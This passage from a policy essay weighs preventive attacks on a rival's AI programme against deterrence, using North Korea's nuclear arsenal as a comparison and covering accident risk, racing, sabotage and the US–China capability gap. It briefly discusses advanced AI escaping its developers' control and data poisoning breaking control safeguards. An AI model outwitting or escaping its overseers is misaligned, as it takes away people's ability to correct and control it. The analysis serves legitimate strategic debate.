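When *a*, the risk of accidents, is 1 percent, good deterrence removes most of the danger. When *a* is 10 percent, the same deterrence leaves a total risk of 11 percent. Perfect deterrence would lower that by only one percentage point, while halving the risk of accidents would lower it by five.

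North Korea's arsenal also has an *a*, because a false alarm or a coup could lead to a launch that Kim didn't want. But a warhead has no aims of its own, and a government can keep it safe mainly by controlling the people around it. The developers of an advanced AI might also have to control a system that can outwit them. Many researchers think this risk is large, though they disagree widely about how large, and nine years without a North Korean nuclear attack don't help estimate it.

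Trying to deter a rival can also raise *a*. Suppose a country rushes to build powerful AI so that its threats are more frightening. Deterrence improves from *e* = 0.5 to 0.9, so the risk of deliberate use falls from 5 to 1 percent. But if rushing raises the risk of an accident from 3 to 8 percent, the total risk rises from 8 to 9 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing usually involves a trade like this, since a company that takes its time over safety may lose. Brundage agrees that companies are already cutting corners. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, and argues that a faster, more open race might be safer. Such a race might prevent some misjudgments, but it would also leave less time to find out whether the systems are safe.

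Sabotage, the main tool of MAIM, has the same drawback. The Modern War Institute warns that feeding an AI corrupted data might break the safeguards that keep it under control, so an attempt to weaken a rival's model could make it more dangerous. For that reason, nuclear powers might eventually agree not to interfere with each other's most dangerous AI.

The risk of accident is an argument for prevention, since Rice's policy does not address it, but it is a weak argument for a country that plans to build the same technology itself. If two countries each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Stopping the rival lowers that only to 10 percent. The rival also has its own reasons to avoid an accident, which would probably hurt it first. The United States might therefore gain by helping China make its AI safer, whereas it would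 never have wanted to make Kim's missiles more reliable.

### How long would prevention last?

After the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. A trained AI model would be even harder for an attacker to track, because it is a file that its owners can copy. Many companies also publish open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights, the numbers learned in training. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress. Most of China's leading companies release their best models as open-weight (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). If an attack destroyed all of a company's own copies of such a model, the company could download it again.

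China would also have little catching up to do. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from which questions the models answer correctly. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more convincing because the center chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private, though it is part of a government that wants American models to be ahead.

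Other measures make the gap look very small. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. But a small difference in scores can represent many months of progress, especially on tests where both models score close to 100 percent. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on graduate-level science questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90, but on a private programming test they scored 78 and 44.

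China has stayed this close even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). They can also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, read blog posts by those companies' researchers, and steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

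If that is right, cutting off these channels could set China back about seven months without any bombing. This may already be happening. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

A physical attack would face a different problem because China has so many AI developers. Israel could stop Syria's nuclear program by bombing one building. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States but dozens of strong ones in China, where they take turns in the lead. Destroying one would leave the others working.

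Destroying enough advanced chips, or the factories that make them, could delay a rival for much longer than destroying its models, because chips can't be copied the way models can. But the attack would have to come before the rival had trained a dangerous model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the rival might still be able to use the model with the chips it had left.

A short delay might be worth more in AI than it was in Iran. A six-month delay would nearly double America's lead over China, which could be decisive if AI is about to speed up its own development. If it isn't, the attacker would have to keep attacking, and at six months per attack, holding China back for five years would take ten attacks.

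### What if the rival already has nuclear weapons?

In 1994 the United States could have attacked North Korea when it had at most one or two nuclear bombs. No country has a similar opportunity against China or the United States, because each had a nuclear arsenal decades before it had advanced AI. Even an early attack on either one's data centers would carry some risk of nuclear war.

That makes prevention much more dangerous, but someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may still favor it. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, or 25 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the rival's AI might kill all 8 billion people, and that the attack would reduce the chance of this by a fifth. Under the rule for preventive war, the attack saves lives on average if that chance is above about 1.6 percent without an attack. But if other developers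 would soon build a similar AI, the attack might reduce the chance by only a fiftieth, and the threshold rises to about 16 percent. So even someone who is very afraid of AI has to show that an attack would do more than postpone it.

Nuclear weapons also don't deter every attack. In 2025 Ukraine, which has none, smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A government might conclude it could get away with a small attack on a data center, especially if it could deny responsibility. But it would be guessing how much its rival would tolerate, and the rival might tolerate less than usual when AI is at stake. In nuclear brinkmanship, as Fearon points out, the side that cares more can outlast a stronger one. If both governments believe that a single AI project will decide whether they survive, both may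 refuse to back down.

### The question from Beijing

Every frontier AI model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese leaders have more immediate reason than American leaders to ask whether they can tolerate a rival's advanced AI. Americans, however, usually discuss tolerance and prevention as choices for the United States.

A Chinese version of Rice would say that China can tolerate American superintelligence if it must, because enough Chinese missiles would survive to destroy American cities. A Chinese McMaster would ask why deterrence should work on a country that is building a national missile defense and whose officials talk about winning an AI race. He would add that the United States attacked Iran twice in nine months. He might also doubt that American companies are separate from the American government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites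 research showing that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest point out that before Beijing started a war over advanced AI, it would have to believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States wants to use it to destroy China's independence. If Chinese leaders put the chances of these at 50, 50 and 30 percent, they would put the danger at 7.5 percent. American reassurance could lower that figure without being completely convincing, but it would have to outlast the president who offered it, and Chinese leaders may doubt that it would. They may also suspect that any government's intentions would change once nobody could stop it.

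China can learn from American AI companies, which gives it a reason for restraint that the United States never had with North Korea. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, spy on them, and then put the technology to better use. An attack that stopped American companies would also deprive Chinese companies of the advances they have been following. The United States learned nothing it needed from Kim's missile program, so destroying that program would not have set back American technology.

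Each channel closed by the American crackdown on copying should lengthen the American lead, but it also gives China less to lose from attacking American AI. Pimpale thinks a country in China's position would have to act early, if at all, because sabotage would come too late once the leader had trained a sufficiently capable AI. Its other options are to build more nuclear weapons or negotiate a treaty. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would have any reason to sign one, but avoiding a preventive attack would be a good reason.

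### What North Korea's survival says about losing the race

The best argument for ignoring the Korean case is that Kim's bomb could never have made him powerful enough to escape punishment. If Rice was wrong about him, the United States could still have retaliated. A country that was wrong about a rival's superintelligence might be unable to retaliate, and a country that lost control of its own might leave no survivors. Kim's nine years of restraint is not evidence of how a government, or an AI, would behave with that kind of power.

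Fearon offers the best reply by comparing North Korea with the loser of an AI race instead of the winner. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless another one protected it. Yet the United States, with every economic and military advantage, has neither overthrown Kim nor made him give up his arsenal. Fearon concludes that even if AI made one country vastly richer and better armed, it still could not safely invade or dictate to a rival that could destroy some of its cities. If so, losing the race would be bad for the United States or China, but not bad enough to justify a preventive war.

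North Korea's record supports him less clearly than he suggests, because artillery and an alliance with China protected the country before it had the bomb and may still protect it. His reply also works only while a country can retaliate, and it doesn't cover accidents. It would do little to reassure America's allies. Goldstein and Salib think that a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world, as South Korea and Japan depend on it to do.
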